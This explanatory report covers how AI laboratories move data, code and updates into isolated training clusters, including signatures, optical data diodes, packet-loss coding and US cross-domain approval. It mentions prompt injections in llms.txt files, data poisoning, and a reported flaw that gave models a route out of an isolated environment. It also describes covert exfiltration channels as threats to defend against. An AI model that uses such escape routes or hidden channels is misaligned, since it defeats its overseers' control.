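# Bringing training data, code and software updates into an isolated AI training environment

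## What an isolated training cluster has to take in

An isolated training cluster is a group of computers for training AI models that has no ordinary network connection to the outside world, so everything must enter by a controlled transfer. Armies, intelligence services and power-station operators have long kept their most sensitive systems on isolated networks, and AI companies have begun to do the same. Isolation suits AI companies less well, because a power station's control system can run for years on much the same software, while a training cluster continually needs new data, new code and other people's software, most of which comes from the internet.

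The strictest form of isolation is the air gap. CISA (2020), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, officially defines it in its glossary as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection, where data moves only manually and under human control. Vendors use the term more loosely. SUSE, a Linux company that publishes instructions for installing AI software offline, distinguishes physical air gaps from logical ones, in which firewall rules leave a tightly restricted connection in place. A logical gap is more convenient but less secure, because the systems are still physically connected.

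Security engineers call the less trusted network, where a transfer starts, the "low side" and the protected network it enters the "high side". The terms are relative, so a company's office network is the high side when a file arrives from the internet and the low side when the same file moves on to the training cluster. Between the two there is usually a staging area, a set of separate systems that hold incoming material while people and software check it.

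Laboratories accept the burdens of isolation mainly to prevent theft and sabotage. A thief would want the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what it can do. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, at a cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A saboteur would want to change the model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by the chip maker NVIDIA and the security vendor Eclypsium in which a compromise of the underlying machines could affect a model's reasoning without being detected by ordinary security tools.

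The leading laboratories have so far only partly isolated their training environments. OpenAI has cut live web access from all training of its most advanced models, which now browse and search a cached copy of the web, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. OpenAI announced the change on October 23, 2026, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut live access from its internal evaluations. OpenAI's systems still have a few outside connections, because some tests cannot run, and staff cannot monitor them, without these connections. Somebody also has to collect, bring in and refresh the cached web, so these measures replace a stream of small page requests with a large import.

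### The inbound items

The largest item is pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, publishes copies of a large part of the public web, and many developers build on them. Its September 2026 crawl came to 2.17 billion pages and 361.4 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes) uncompressed, according to *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The amount a laboratory has to move depends on which parts it keeps. For the August crawl, which was almost the same size, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes for the compressed raw pages and 5.84 tebibytes for the compressed text alone.

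Software packages are smaller in total but change constantly. PyPI, the public index from which most Python programs get their components, received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, or over 10,000 a day (PyPI, 2025). The whole index takes up 43.6 terabytes according to PyPI's statistics, less than half the size of one month's compressed raw crawl. A laboratory could therefore copy all of it, but the copy would include every malicious package in the index.

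Isolated clusters now regularly import outside model weights too. In *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, Mitchell (2026) reported on a Palantir product that brings NVIDIA's open Nemotron models into isolated US government systems, where agencies can train them further on their own data.

The table lists these alongside the other things a cluster needs. Sizes and frequencies without a cited source are rough orders of magnitude and will vary between laboratories.

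| Item | Typical size | How often it changes | Does it run as code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | About 360 TiB per monthly crawl uncompressed, about 6 TiB as compressed text (Common Crawl) | Monthly at the source; a laboratory may import in bulk before a training run | No, but it shapes the model |
| Evaluation data | Megabytes to gigabytes | When researchers adopt a new test | Partly: coding tests include programs |
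| Outside model weights | Gigabytes to terabytes; frontier models reach terabytes (RAND) | With each release the laboratory wants | Weights are numbers, but some file formats can run code on loading |
| Research code | Kilobytes to megabytes per change | Daily | Yes |
| Packages and containers (software bundled with everything it needs to run) | 43.6 TB for the whole Python index (PyPI); often gigabytes per container | Thousands of new files a day at the source | Yes, sometimes during installation |
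| Drivers and firmware | Megabytes to a few gigabytes | Every few weeks or months, plus urgent fixes | Yes, with deep control of the machine |
| Vulnerability and malware-signature data | Megabytes to gigabytes | Daily at the source | No: scanners read it |

The last column, the traditional way to rank danger, is less reliable for AI training. It treats programs as more dangerous than documents because only programs can act. But pretraining text is meant to change how a model behaves, even though it never executes, and a model that works as an agent may follow instructions it finds in a document. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states, would therefore have them screen everything a model could take as input, including images and configuration files.

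Vulnerability data is easy to overlook because nobody trains or builds anything with it. Without it, staff inside cannot learn that software they installed last month has a known vulnerability. Isolation keeps many attackers away from a flaw, but it also delays the repair, which has to cross the boundary too. In *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored article in Intelligence Community News, Tom Tapley of the software-security vendor Sonatype writes that if a bad component turns up after deployment, a programme with weekly transfers can replace it in days, while one that treats each transfer as an exceptional event may need three months. Sonatype sells tools for this problem, but the arithmetic applies to any isolated programme.

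### Harmful content, tampering and leaks

A transfer can go wrong in three ways, and each needs its own defence.

The item may be harmful from the start, because its author is hostile or somebody broke into the author's systems. The cluster then receives an exact copy of it. This happens in ordinary material. Some website owners now publish llms.txt files, which hold information for AI systems that visit the site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of them and found that a few contained prompt injections, text that tries to hijack a model that reads it. The crawler had correctly copied what was on the web. Packages have a similar problem, which AI coding assistants may be making worse by replacing the programmer who used to type the package name and acted as a kind of reviewer. Tapley points out that an assistant picks packages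 from a fixed snapshot of what existed when its developer trained it, and cannot tell a genuine package from a lookalike that appeared last week.

Tampering happens later, when somebody alters a sound item between its publisher and the cluster. This could happen on a download server, on a courier's drive, or in the staging area. The staging area is a particular concern because every import passes through it and files that may be malicious are opened there. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a government guide to moving data between networks with different levels of trust, treats attacks on the transfer system itself as a separate class of threat that includes interference with the equipment before delivery.

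A leak occurs when the route that brings material in also lets data out. Most network connections work in both directions, because a computer must send a request to get a file, and a request can contain data. Removable drives can also carry data out if they leave the building again. The Australian guide describes the combined attack, in which someone on the low side sends malicious software to the high side to pass secrets back along the return path. OpenAI hosted an internal package service so that its models could install software, and in 2026 a flaw in that service gave them a route out of an isolated environment, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

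Engineers can remove the return path by making the route physically one-way, usually with a data diode, hardware that can carry data in only one direction. GCSB's *Diodes*, a chapter of New Zealand's government security manual, explains that this makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to get information out.

A one-way link prevents leaks through that link but doesn't address the other two dangers, because it delivers a poisoned document or a doctored driver as faithfully as a clean one. Malicious software that arrives this way cannot report back over the link, but it can still corrupt a training run or delete months of saved work. If the laboratory has another channel for sending results out, malware may try to hide data there, and according to the Australian guide, the ways of hiding data inside valid data are effectively unlimited. In *Cross domain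 approach and architecture* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to treat cross-domain work as a way of managing risk in their data flows and to stop expecting a single appliance to eliminate it.

### Hashes and signatures

The usual defence against tampering is to compare fingerprints. A hash function computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from a file of any length. For a file that contains only the word "hello", SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes a single bit of the file, but the 64 characters then begin 185f8db3 and bear no visible relation to the earlier ones. A 100-gigabyte file also produces 64 characters. Nobody has published a practical method for making two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

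Suppose a publisher posts a driver and its hash on a website. A technician downloads the driver on the low side, carries it across and computes its hash on the high side. If the result matches the posted hash, the file is bit for bit identical to the one used to compute the posted hash, but the match does not show who computed it. An attacker who controls the website can replace both the driver and the hash, and the technician's check will still produce a match.

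A digital signature fixes this weakness with a pair of mathematically related keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and distributes the public key. To sign a file m, the publisher computes its hash H(m) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature s. Anyone with the public key can then run a test on m and s that succeeds only if s was made with the matching private key and m has not changed since. The attacker on the website can still swap the driver and compute a new hash, but cannot produce a signature that passes. The test needs no network connection, so it suits an isolated cluster well, provided the laboratory has already received the right public key by a route it trusts.

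A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature would still be valid if a thief had the key, or if malicious code had entered the publisher's source before signing. Provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source and build process produced a file, also cover the step before signing. A publisher who discovers a theft can revoke the key, and computers on the internet may receive the revocation within hours, but an isolated cluster will keep accepting the stolen key until somebody brings the revocation inside.

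A laboratory can also sign files itself. *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, by the data diode vendor OPSWAT, describes a design in which the sending side validates each file, can inspect or sanitise it, and then signs it so that the receiving side will detect any later change. Sanitising an incoming file rewrites it, so the original publisher's signature no longer verifies. The staging area therefore has to check that signature first, then clean the file and add the laboratory's own signature.

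### Harm and origin are separate questions

Staff who check an import need to know whether it is harmful and whether it came from the expected source. Hashes and signatures give a clear yes or no about the source but don't show whether the item is harmful. For that, staff rely on scanners, human reviewers and tests for poisoned data, which provide only estimates.

An authentic update can still be harmful if an attacker controls the vendor's systems, and an unsigned script from a stranger may be safe. For web data, a matching hash can show that an archive is the one Common Crawl published, but it can't verify where the pages inside came from. In the September 2026 crawl, those pages came from 33.2 million registered domains, and their authors almost never sign what they write.

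Checks for harm are weaker than they often look. Tapley argues that current import procedures for classified networks check an item's origin and look for known malware, but do not identify the software's components. When Sonatype scanned the components shipped in an open-source flight-control program, the scan reported no violations, but a third of the components had no usable version number. The scanner looks up known flaws by version, so it could not have flagged any in those components.

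The situation is worse for training data. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of adversarial content an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They still recommend that laboratories hold all outside data in staging areas, physically separate from internal systems, until it passes screening. This keeps unscreened data out, but it relies on screening that they do not trust to stop sophisticated attackers.

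A component that seemed harmless at import can also need urgent attention later, when a researcher elsewhere publishes a flaw in it, even though nothing in the cluster has changed. In Intelligence Community News, Tapley recommends keeping a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each piece of software, and checking it against new vulnerability data whenever a transfer brings some in.

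## One-way links and the optical data diode

Files can enter an isolated cluster on a drive carried by a courier or over a cable. A data diode lets a laboratory import files over a cable all day without giving computers on the high side any way to reply.

Governments developed the data diode for classified networks. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report from Australia's defence research organisation, traces the research to a 1988 paper by Fred Cohen, who used the name "digital diode". The organisation, later called DST Group, says its scientist Mark Anderson invented a security system called STUBS in 1991 and led the invention of its successor, Starlight, in 1992. The Tenix Group took a licence to the technology in 1996. *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes how Curt Nilsen built a link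 there from a light-emitting diode and a photodetector to send unclassified arms-control data to users of both classified and unclassified systems. By 2010 the Dutch company Fox-IT was seeking the highest available security rating for a commercial diode, on terms set out in *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Gedrojc, 2010).

### One file's route through the diode

For example, a 1 GB software package that has passed its checks in the staging area goes by ordinary file transfer to the sending proxy, a computer on the low side. This transfer uses two-way communication, which goes no further than the proxy. The proxy splits the file into numbered packets and passes them to a network card, where a laser turns the bits into pulses of light. The light travels along a single optical fibre to a detector on the high side, which turns it back into an electrical signal. The receiving proxy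 there puts the packets in order, checks that the file is complete and delivers it by another ordinary file transfer.

The detector cannot emit light, and no fibre runs from any transmitter on the high side to a receiver on the low side. Stevens calls the missing fibre the essential part of the device. Most optical network equipment has separate fibres for sending and receiving, so an engineer can leave one out and confirm by eye that it is absent. Stevens rules out optical equipment that uses one fibre in both directions. Copper is also less suitable because faster copper Ethernet sends and receives on all its wires at once, as Gleeson and Donovan point out in *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*. The paper describes a diode they built at the organisation that runs Australia's research reactor.

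Manufacturers build optical diodes in different ways. The Fox diode is a sealed aluminium box between the two proxies. It converts incoming light to an electrical signal and then back to light, and its output port has no working input. The box contains no software, firmware or memory, and passes on everything it receives without interpreting it, according to van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh's *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (2023). The Danish company Arbit uses a small module that plugs into the receiving equipment and has a light detector but nothing that can emit light, according to Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025).

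The hardware can be very cheap, although some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) describe a diode they built for about $70 from two converters that join copper and fibre networks and a splitter that divides a beam of light. They covered the receiving converter's transmitter with electrical tape.

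### Replacing protocols that need a reply

Ordinary network equipment expects answers at several stages, and a diode blocks all of them.

A one-way fibre link can fail before any data is sent, because a network card normally treats the link as dead unless light is coming in. Many cards also negotiate a speed with the other end. Stevens used a spare transceiver to shine light into the sender's input. Story and den Besten used their splitter to send some of the sender's light back to it. Gleeson and Donovan had to turn off speed negotiation, along with a safety feature that shuts down any link it detects as one-way.

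The sending proxy then needs the receiver's hardware address. Computers usually find this through the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP), in which one machine broadcasts a query and the target machine replies with its address. No reply can travel back through a diode, so an administrator enters the address by hand, or the software broadcasts packets to every machine on the small network behind the diode.

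The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most web pages and file downloads, also fails. A TCP sender transmits an opening packet and waits for the receiver to acknowledge it before sending data. Over a diode that acknowledgement never arrives, so the transfer never begins. TCP also uses later acknowledgements to decide what to resend. The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) has no opening exchange or acknowledgements, so it works over a diode, but it does not guarantee that packets arrive, or that they arrive in order.

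The proxies have to supply what UDP lacks. In Stevens's prototype, the sender first sends a small packet with the file's type, length, origin, destination and serial number, then the file, then a packet that marks the end. Gleeson and Donovan removed the acknowledgements from the Trivial File Transfer Protocol, an old protocol that already numbers its packets. In both designs, the low side has to start every import. A researcher on the high side cannot click a link to fetch a package, because the request would have to travel the wrong way through the diode.

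### Lost packets and how to replace them

Suppose the sending proxy divides the 1 GB file into packets of 8,000 bytes, which makes 125,000 packets. If each packet independently has a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, the probability that all of them arrive is

(1 − 0.000001)^125,000 ≈ e^(−0.125) ≈ 0.88.

About 12% of such files therefore arrive incomplete, and even one missing packet will make the file's hash wrong.

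The simplest remedy is to send everything twice. If the receiving proxy can combine the copies, the file is incomplete only when both copies of the same packet are lost. The probability of this is one in a trillion for each packet and about one in eight million for the file. A proxy that instead waited for one complete copy would fail about 1.4% of the time. Sending twice halves the link's usable capacity.

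Erasure coding protects against packet loss with less extra data than sending repeated copies. The sender computes repair packets from the data, and the receiver uses them to rebuild missing packets. For example, suppose the sender has three four-bit packets, 1011, 0110 and 1100. It adds a repair packet, 0001, so that when the four packets are written one above another, each column contains an even number of ones. If the second packet is lost, the receiver can work out that it was 0110, because only that value gives every column an even number of ones. More elaborate schemes, such as Reed–Solomon codes, produce r repair packets from k data packets so that any k of the k + r packets are enough to recover the data.

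If the proxy adds two repair packets to each block of 100, a block fails only when three or more of its 102 packets are lost. If each packet still has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being lost, the chance that any of the file's 1,250 blocks fails is about one in five billion. The repair packets add only 2% to the traffic.

Real losses are not independent, however. Story and den Besten logged individual packets over terabytes of transfers and traced 99.99% of the losses to a receiving program that read its packets too slowly. By default, Linux holds up to 213 kilobytes of arriving UDP data until the program reads it, and at one gigabit per second this buffer fills in less than two milliseconds. If the program pauses for longer, perhaps to write to disk, the computer discards whatever arrives next, so neighbouring packets are lost together. On Apple computers, Story and den Besten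 saw up to 80 consecutive packets lost in a single burst.

Suppose the average loss in the example stays at one packet in a million, but the packets disappear in runs of 80. A burst then hits only about one file in 640, so without repair packets fewer files fail than before. But a burst almost always destroys more packets than the two repair packets in a block can replace, so the failure rate with erasure coding rises from one in five billion to about one in 640.

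The remedy is to keep the repair information far from the data it protects. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends 100 packets and then repeats all 100, so it can survive a burst of up to 100 lost packets. An erasure code can also survive such bursts by spreading neighbouring packets across different blocks, or by adding far more repair data.

They also tested three existing open-source programs on Linux, sending one gigabit (125 MB) of random data 10,000 times at each setting. The speeds in the table are the data size divided by the average time.

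| Program and protection against loss | Complete transfers | Average time | Data speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat, none | 93.89% | 2.07 s, including a one-second wait at the end | About 0.9 Gbit/s while sending |
| UDPcast, none, no speed limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s | 0.62 Gbit/s |
| UDPcast, 32 repair packets per 128 data packets, limited to 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s | 0.25 Gbit/s |
| lidi, 2% repair data (its default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s | 0.90 Gbit/s |
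| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s | 0.62 Gbit/s |
| pydiode, everything sent once, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s | 0.83 Gbit/s |
| pydiode, everything sent twice, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s | 0.43 Gbit/s |

The results for lidi, which comes from France's national cybersecurity agency, fit the burst explanation. Lidi groups data into blocks of about 500 packets, so its default setting provides about ten repair packets per block. The failed transfers that overflowed the receiver's storage lost a median of 57 packets. With 50% repair data, lidi recovered every transfer that had such losses.

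Slowing the sender is a less dependable remedy. Stevens recommended it when the receiving machine could not keep up, and it usually helped in Story and den Besten's tests. But when one thread of the receiving program both read packets and wrote them out, only 33% of transfers succeeded at half speed, compared with 99.6% at full speed. Moving the writing to a separate thread raised the half-speed success rate to 100%. The design of the receiving proxy therefore affects reliability more than the optics do.

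Even 10,000 transfers without a failure are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about three in 10,000, or two or three failed transfers per terabyte sent in pieces of this size, so a laboratory still needs to check each file on arrival.

### Rated speeds

Commercial diodes are rated for much higher speeds. The Fox diode comes in 1 and 10 gigabit per second versions, and the certified Arbit diode also runs at 10. At 10 gigabits per second, our 1 GB file would take at least 0.8 seconds, compared with about 13 seconds using the fastest reliable open-source setting in the table. Thales, a French defence company, advertises up to 25 gigabits per second. Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Talon Torrent Data Diodes* (2025) lists file transfer at up to 100 gigabits per second, and Patton, an American equipment maker, reaches the same speed by combining four 25 gigabit channels.

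Buyers should treat the highest of these figures as upper limits. Story and den Besten note that commercial vendors do not publish reliability data, and a faster laser leaves the receiving program less time to process each packet. For an 8,000-byte packet, that time falls from 64 microseconds at one gigabit per second to 0.64 microseconds at 100 gigabits per second. A laboratory that plans to import whole web crawls should test the complete path, including the disks at both ends.

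### What the certificates cover

Governments evaluate diodes under the Common Criteria, an international standard with assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7. The Fox and Arbit diodes both hold certificates at EAL7, which requires a formal, mathematical model of the security policy. Arbit's certificate runs until February 18, 2031, according to BSI (2026), the German cybersecurity agency that issued it.

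The level describes how thoroughly evaluators examined a claim, and for a diode the claim is narrow. Ton (2023) reports in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* that the evaluators spent ten days testing whether a signal from the receiving network could reach the diode's other connections, including its power supply. They did not rate the safety of the files the diode passes on. Arbit's security target explicitly excludes any guarantee that incoming data will reach the other end, and treats the company's transfer software as optional and outside the certified device.

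The certificates also depend on how the owner installs the hardware. For the Fox diode, van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that the two networks have no other connection. Story and den Besten's test computers would not have met this condition, because an ordinary Ethernet cable ran between them to automate the trials. The cable was harmless in an experiment, but in a real installation it would let data bypass the diode.

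The owner also has to power the diode from a supply that the high side cannot control. The Fox diode sends a steady light back to the low side so that the sender's network card treats the link as live. If malicious software on the high side could switch the diode's power on and off, it could blink that light to send out a message.

### Firewalls, software rules and opposed diodes

A firewall inspects traffic in software and applies rules about what may pass. An administrator can allow only connections that start on the low side, but acknowledgements still travel back, and Arbit Cyber Defence Systems warns that unwanted information can hide inside permitted traffic. An attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall or steals an administrator's password can also change the rules. An optical data diode has no fibre to carry data back, so changing software cannot open a return path. Owl Cyber Defense's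 *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* explains that US rules for classified networks accordingly treat one-way hardware as essential for connections to less trusted networks.

Some vendors also use "diode" for software that enforces one-way transfer. Isode, a British software company, describes its M-Guard appliance as an application-level data diode because it lets messages in XML, a structured text format, pass in only one direction. Unlike an optical diode, such a product can inspect the messages, but users must trust its code to keep the transfer one-way.

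Two diodes facing opposite ways restore a two-way path. Owl Cyber Defense sells a bidirectional version of one of its diodes, and its *How Can SIEM Work with Air-Gapped Networks?* describes systems that coordinate several diodes for applications that need replies. The advantages over a firewall are that engineers can inspect each direction separately and no network session runs straight through. But an attacker can send instructions in through one diode and get stolen data out through the other. The certified use of the Fox diode rules out this arrangement by requiring all units between the two networks to face the same way.

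In the 1990s, the US Naval Research Laboratory tried a compromise, a "data pump" with a large channel into the high side and a small one back for acknowledgements. The acknowledgements make delivery more reliable, but malicious software on the high side may be able to signal by varying their timing. Stevens judged that evaluators would find a pump significantly harder to assess than a diode.

### Does a diode secure an import?

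A diode pointing into the high side stops secrets from leaving through that link. Several vendors claim more, but often for installations where the diode points outward. Power stations commonly use diodes to send readings out while blocking commands from coming in. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* says that no inbound threat can reach equipment through the company's outbound gateways. A training cluster that imports data has its diode pointing inward, so the diode doesn't protect it from attacks in the incoming files.

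Hash checks and filters have the same limits on a one-way link as on any other route, because the diode adds nothing to either check. Owl's article on air-gapped networks nevertheless claims that a one-way path with both ensures that software updates are authentic and free of malware. Stevens warned as early as 1999 that imported programs and infected Word documents could destroy data or overload the receiving system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise treats a diode without further enforcement as an incomplete defence.

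The receiving proxy is also a target because it has to read whatever the low side sends. If its program mishandles a malformed packet, an attacker may be able to run code on the high side. The attacker would see no response, which makes the attack harder, but could obtain the same software and practice on it first. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of code in pydiode and 7,709 in UDPcast, a manageable amount to audit. They counted 3,592 in lidi, but it also relies on 887,355 lines of other people's code.

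An attacker on the low side could also try to stop imports by making the receiving software fail. In the tests, lidi's receiver never exited after a failed transfer, and UDPcast's once hung for hours, apparently because it had missed an opening packet. Stevens suggests putting a packet filter in front of the receiving proxy to admit only the traffic the diode software uses. This limits what an attacker can send but leaves that software exposed.

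A compromised sending proxy could alter a file before transmission. The hash that pydiode sends with each transfer would not reveal this, because the sending program computes it. The high side needs a signature made before the file reached the proxy, with a key that the proxy does not hold.

An attacker may also find a return path that bypasses the diode. Gleeson and Donovan hid a small circuit board and a mobile-phone module inside a computer on the protected side of an outbound diode. The board emulated a keyboard and typed commands that arrived by text message, and the attacker could then read the results through the diode. With an inbound diode, instructions would arrive through the diode and stolen data would leave by radio.

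### Learning about failures without a return path

The sending proxy cannot tell whether a file has arrived, so the high side has to check for missing files. In Stevens's design, every transmission has a serial number, and a program on the high side looks for missing numbers and damaged files. The program can miss the loss of the latest transmission, because no higher number has arrived to reveal the gap. He therefore proposes that the low side regularly send a list of everything it has transmitted.

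The low side keeps copies of what it sends. When something is missing, a person takes the list of serial numbers to the low side and asks for those files again. Stevens advises against sending the list electronically, because that could create a covert channel.

A handwritten list can also leak a little information if malicious software on the high side chooses which files to report as missing. Each of 1,000 files is either on the list or off it, so the list can encode up to 1,000 bits, enough for three 256-bit encryption keys. Staff can limit this by requesting whole batches instead of individual files. With batches of 100, the list could encode at most ten bits, but this would mean resending many files that had already arrived.

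## How the United States approves devices between classified networks

A data diode lets data flow in only one direction but doesn't inspect the content. The US government also wants to inspect it, because its classified networks constantly exchange data with allies, contractors and less secret networks. It therefore uses cross-domain solutions, which move data between networks of different trust levels and enforce rules on what may pass.

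*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), describes three kinds of cross domain solution. An access solution lets someone on the more classified network (the high side) operate a computer on the less classified one (the low side). Keystrokes and mouse movements go to the low side and images of the screen come back, but no files cross. A researcher could use one to read the live web from inside an isolated environment, although the keystrokes could also carry secrets out. A transfer solution moves data in one or both directions and filters it on the way. A multi-level solution stores data of several classifications together and uses labels to decide who can see what. A training cluster that imports files needs a transfer solution. This need not involve a cable, since *Birds of a Feather*, a Sandia presentation (Bachicha, 2022), also counts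 systems that rely on hand-carried media.

Adam contrasts these devices with firewalls, which block selected traffic and let the rest through. A cross-domain solution blocks everything except a few kinds of traffic, such as e-mail and file transfer, and it forwards no network packets. Commercial testing is enough for a firewall, but the government runs its own tests on cross-domain solutions.

### The NSA office and Raise the Bar

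The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO), part of the National Security Agency, sets the security requirements for these devices and oversees their testing. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the office also researches threats to them.

The office's legal basis changed in June 2026, when the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* rescinded an earlier White House memorandum, *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022). The earlier memorandum had named the office and required agencies to report whether their devices had the latest patches, how far their upgrades had progressed, and what funding problems stood in the way. NSA's director still tests products for approval, but now sets requirements through a committee that includes the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the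 White House budget office. The committee had 90 days to decide which orders issued under the old memorandum to keep, so the reporting duties depend on its decision.

NCDSMO calls its requirements Raise the Bar. It first published them in 2018, according to the vendor Green Hills Software, and Adam says it updates them every year. They apply to devices that protect US classified information and to devices sold for export. NSA keeps the documents on restricted government networks, so outsiders have to rely on vendors' accounts and on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a public catalogue from the US standards institute. Its entry on information flow, AC-4, lists many controls written mainly for cross-domain solutions. Green Hills says that Raise the Bar goes well beyond the controls in NIST's risk framework, so NSA probably requires more than the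 public list includes.

### What the requirements prevent

Raise the Bar's rule on one-way hardware covers all traffic to or from a "high threat" network, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*. The rule guards against software flaws that could open a return path through a firewall. A network counts as high threat if an attacker is or could be operating there, its security is weak, or its owner is unknown. The internet qualifies, and so would most office networks connected to it. These include nearly every low-side network an AI company might import from.

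Owl's devices also pass only the content of each packet, which stops attacks hidden in the packet headers, which a content filter might never check.

Vendors summarise the requirements for filters as RAIN (redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable). Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* interprets this as requiring two independent filters for each type of data. NIST defines independence strictly; for example, two filters for JPEG images should use image libraries from different vendors and run as separate processes.

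Suppose each of two filters misses one malicious image in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one in 10,000 will get past both. If the mistakes come from a flaw in a library that both use, one in 100 will still get through. The real figure probably lies in between, because even filters with separate code can share mistakes, such as when two programmers misread the same ambiguous file specification.

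"Always invoked" and "non-bypassable" concern the path between filters. NIST wants the filters for each type of data in a single line, because parallel branches create ways around them. An engineer might run four copies of a filter side by side for speed and misconfigure one, so that a quarter of the files cross unchecked. A single line avoids this, but files move through it only as fast as the slowest filter allows.

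The table lists other NIST controls and the failures they guard against. NIST explains some of these failures, and the others follow from what the controls forbid.

| NIST control | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Identify a file by its content as well as its name | An attacker renames a program as an image |
| Limit how deeply files can sit inside other files | An attack hides in an archive that the inspection tool cannot fully unpack |
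| Stop encrypted or unrecognised data from bypassing inspection | The device approves content it cannot read |
| Rebuild data from a standard internal form | Hidden data survives inside a valid file |
| Confirm that every filter finished without error, in the right order | A filter crashes and the device treats the file as approved |
| Keep rejected content off the receiving side | A rejected file corrupts the protected system |
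| Keep the process that links two filter pipelines very simple | A flaw in that process undermines the filters on both sides |
| Record what each filter did | Investigators cannot establish how a harmful file got through |

### Approval, step by step

Approval starts with a support office inside the agency that wants a device. That office first asks whether the agency needs one. If it does, Adam recommends buying or modifying a device that NCDSMO has already approved, and building a new one only as a last resort. A new device takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

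A new device's design is reviewed before any laboratory work. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, the vendor, the agency and NCDSMO agree on what the device is for, and the design documents then show how it meets each requirement. The documents can go through many revisions, and Owl says this phase is typically the longest.

An NCDSMO-approved laboratory then tests the device for six to nine months, according to Owl, and tries to break into it. Adam says a full assessment covers every feature, even those the customer does not plan to use. The assessment produces a technical risk rating, which officials weigh together with the sensitivity of the data and the risk posed by the partner at the other end.

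A device that passes can go on NCDSMO's list of approved products, called the baseline. Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR*, for example, announces that a device of that name joined the list after months of testing, which lets Secret and Top Secret sites select it. Adam says a device must be on the list before anyone deploys it, but Owl says the submission for listing comes after the first site's authorization.

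The site assessment checks the device again once engineers have connected it to the systems it will serve. A device that performed well in the laboratory can still have the wrong rules loaded, or expose a weakness in a neighbouring system that the laboratory tests did not cover. The testers also confirm that the device has the approved configuration.

An authorizing official then considers the test results and the mission's needs, and decides whether to let the device operate. An official who authorizes it formally accepts the remaining risk as worth taking for a particular purpose. The authorization usually covers only the specific type of installation that the official considered, so a second agency cannot simply copy the decision.

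The device needs new approval every year and has to go back for testing when it changes. A "delta" assessment covers everything that has changed since the last test, and a "regression" assessment covers fixes for problems the laboratory found. Rule sets have a separate category of test. All patches come from the vendor, so the device itself also needs regular imports.

Owl Cyber Defense says the whole process takes months or years. The agency or military branch that sponsors a device often pays the assessment fees, but neither Owl nor Adam says how much these are or how long a site assessment takes. In an earlier note on Raise the Bar, Owl expected the more complex designs to affect cost and performance and to drive some vendors out of the market.

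### A structured message and a software bundle

Suppose a low-side server sends the training cluster a vulnerability notice, a short XML message with four fields: package name, version number, severity score and date. A device that follows the NIST controls would handle it roughly as follows.

1. It confirms which server sent the message, ends the network session and extracts the content.
2. It checks that the content really is a vulnerability notice, whatever the filename, and splits it into its four fields.
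3. A filter applies the rules. The name may contain up to 64 letters, digits and hyphens, the version up to 20 digits and dots, the score must lie between 0 and 10, and the date must exist.
4. A second filter, with different code, applies the same rules again.
5. The device writes a new message from the four approved values, which removes comments, extra fields and odd spacing that might hide data.
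6. A control program confirms that both filters finished properly and records the results. The message then crosses the diode, and a new session delivers it.

The filters tightly limit what an attacker who controls the server can send. The length rule would reject a 40,000-character version number meant to crash the program that reads it. But the attacker could change a severity score from 9.8 to 2.1, and the false notice would pass every filter. To detect the change, the cluster needs a signature from the original notice's publisher.

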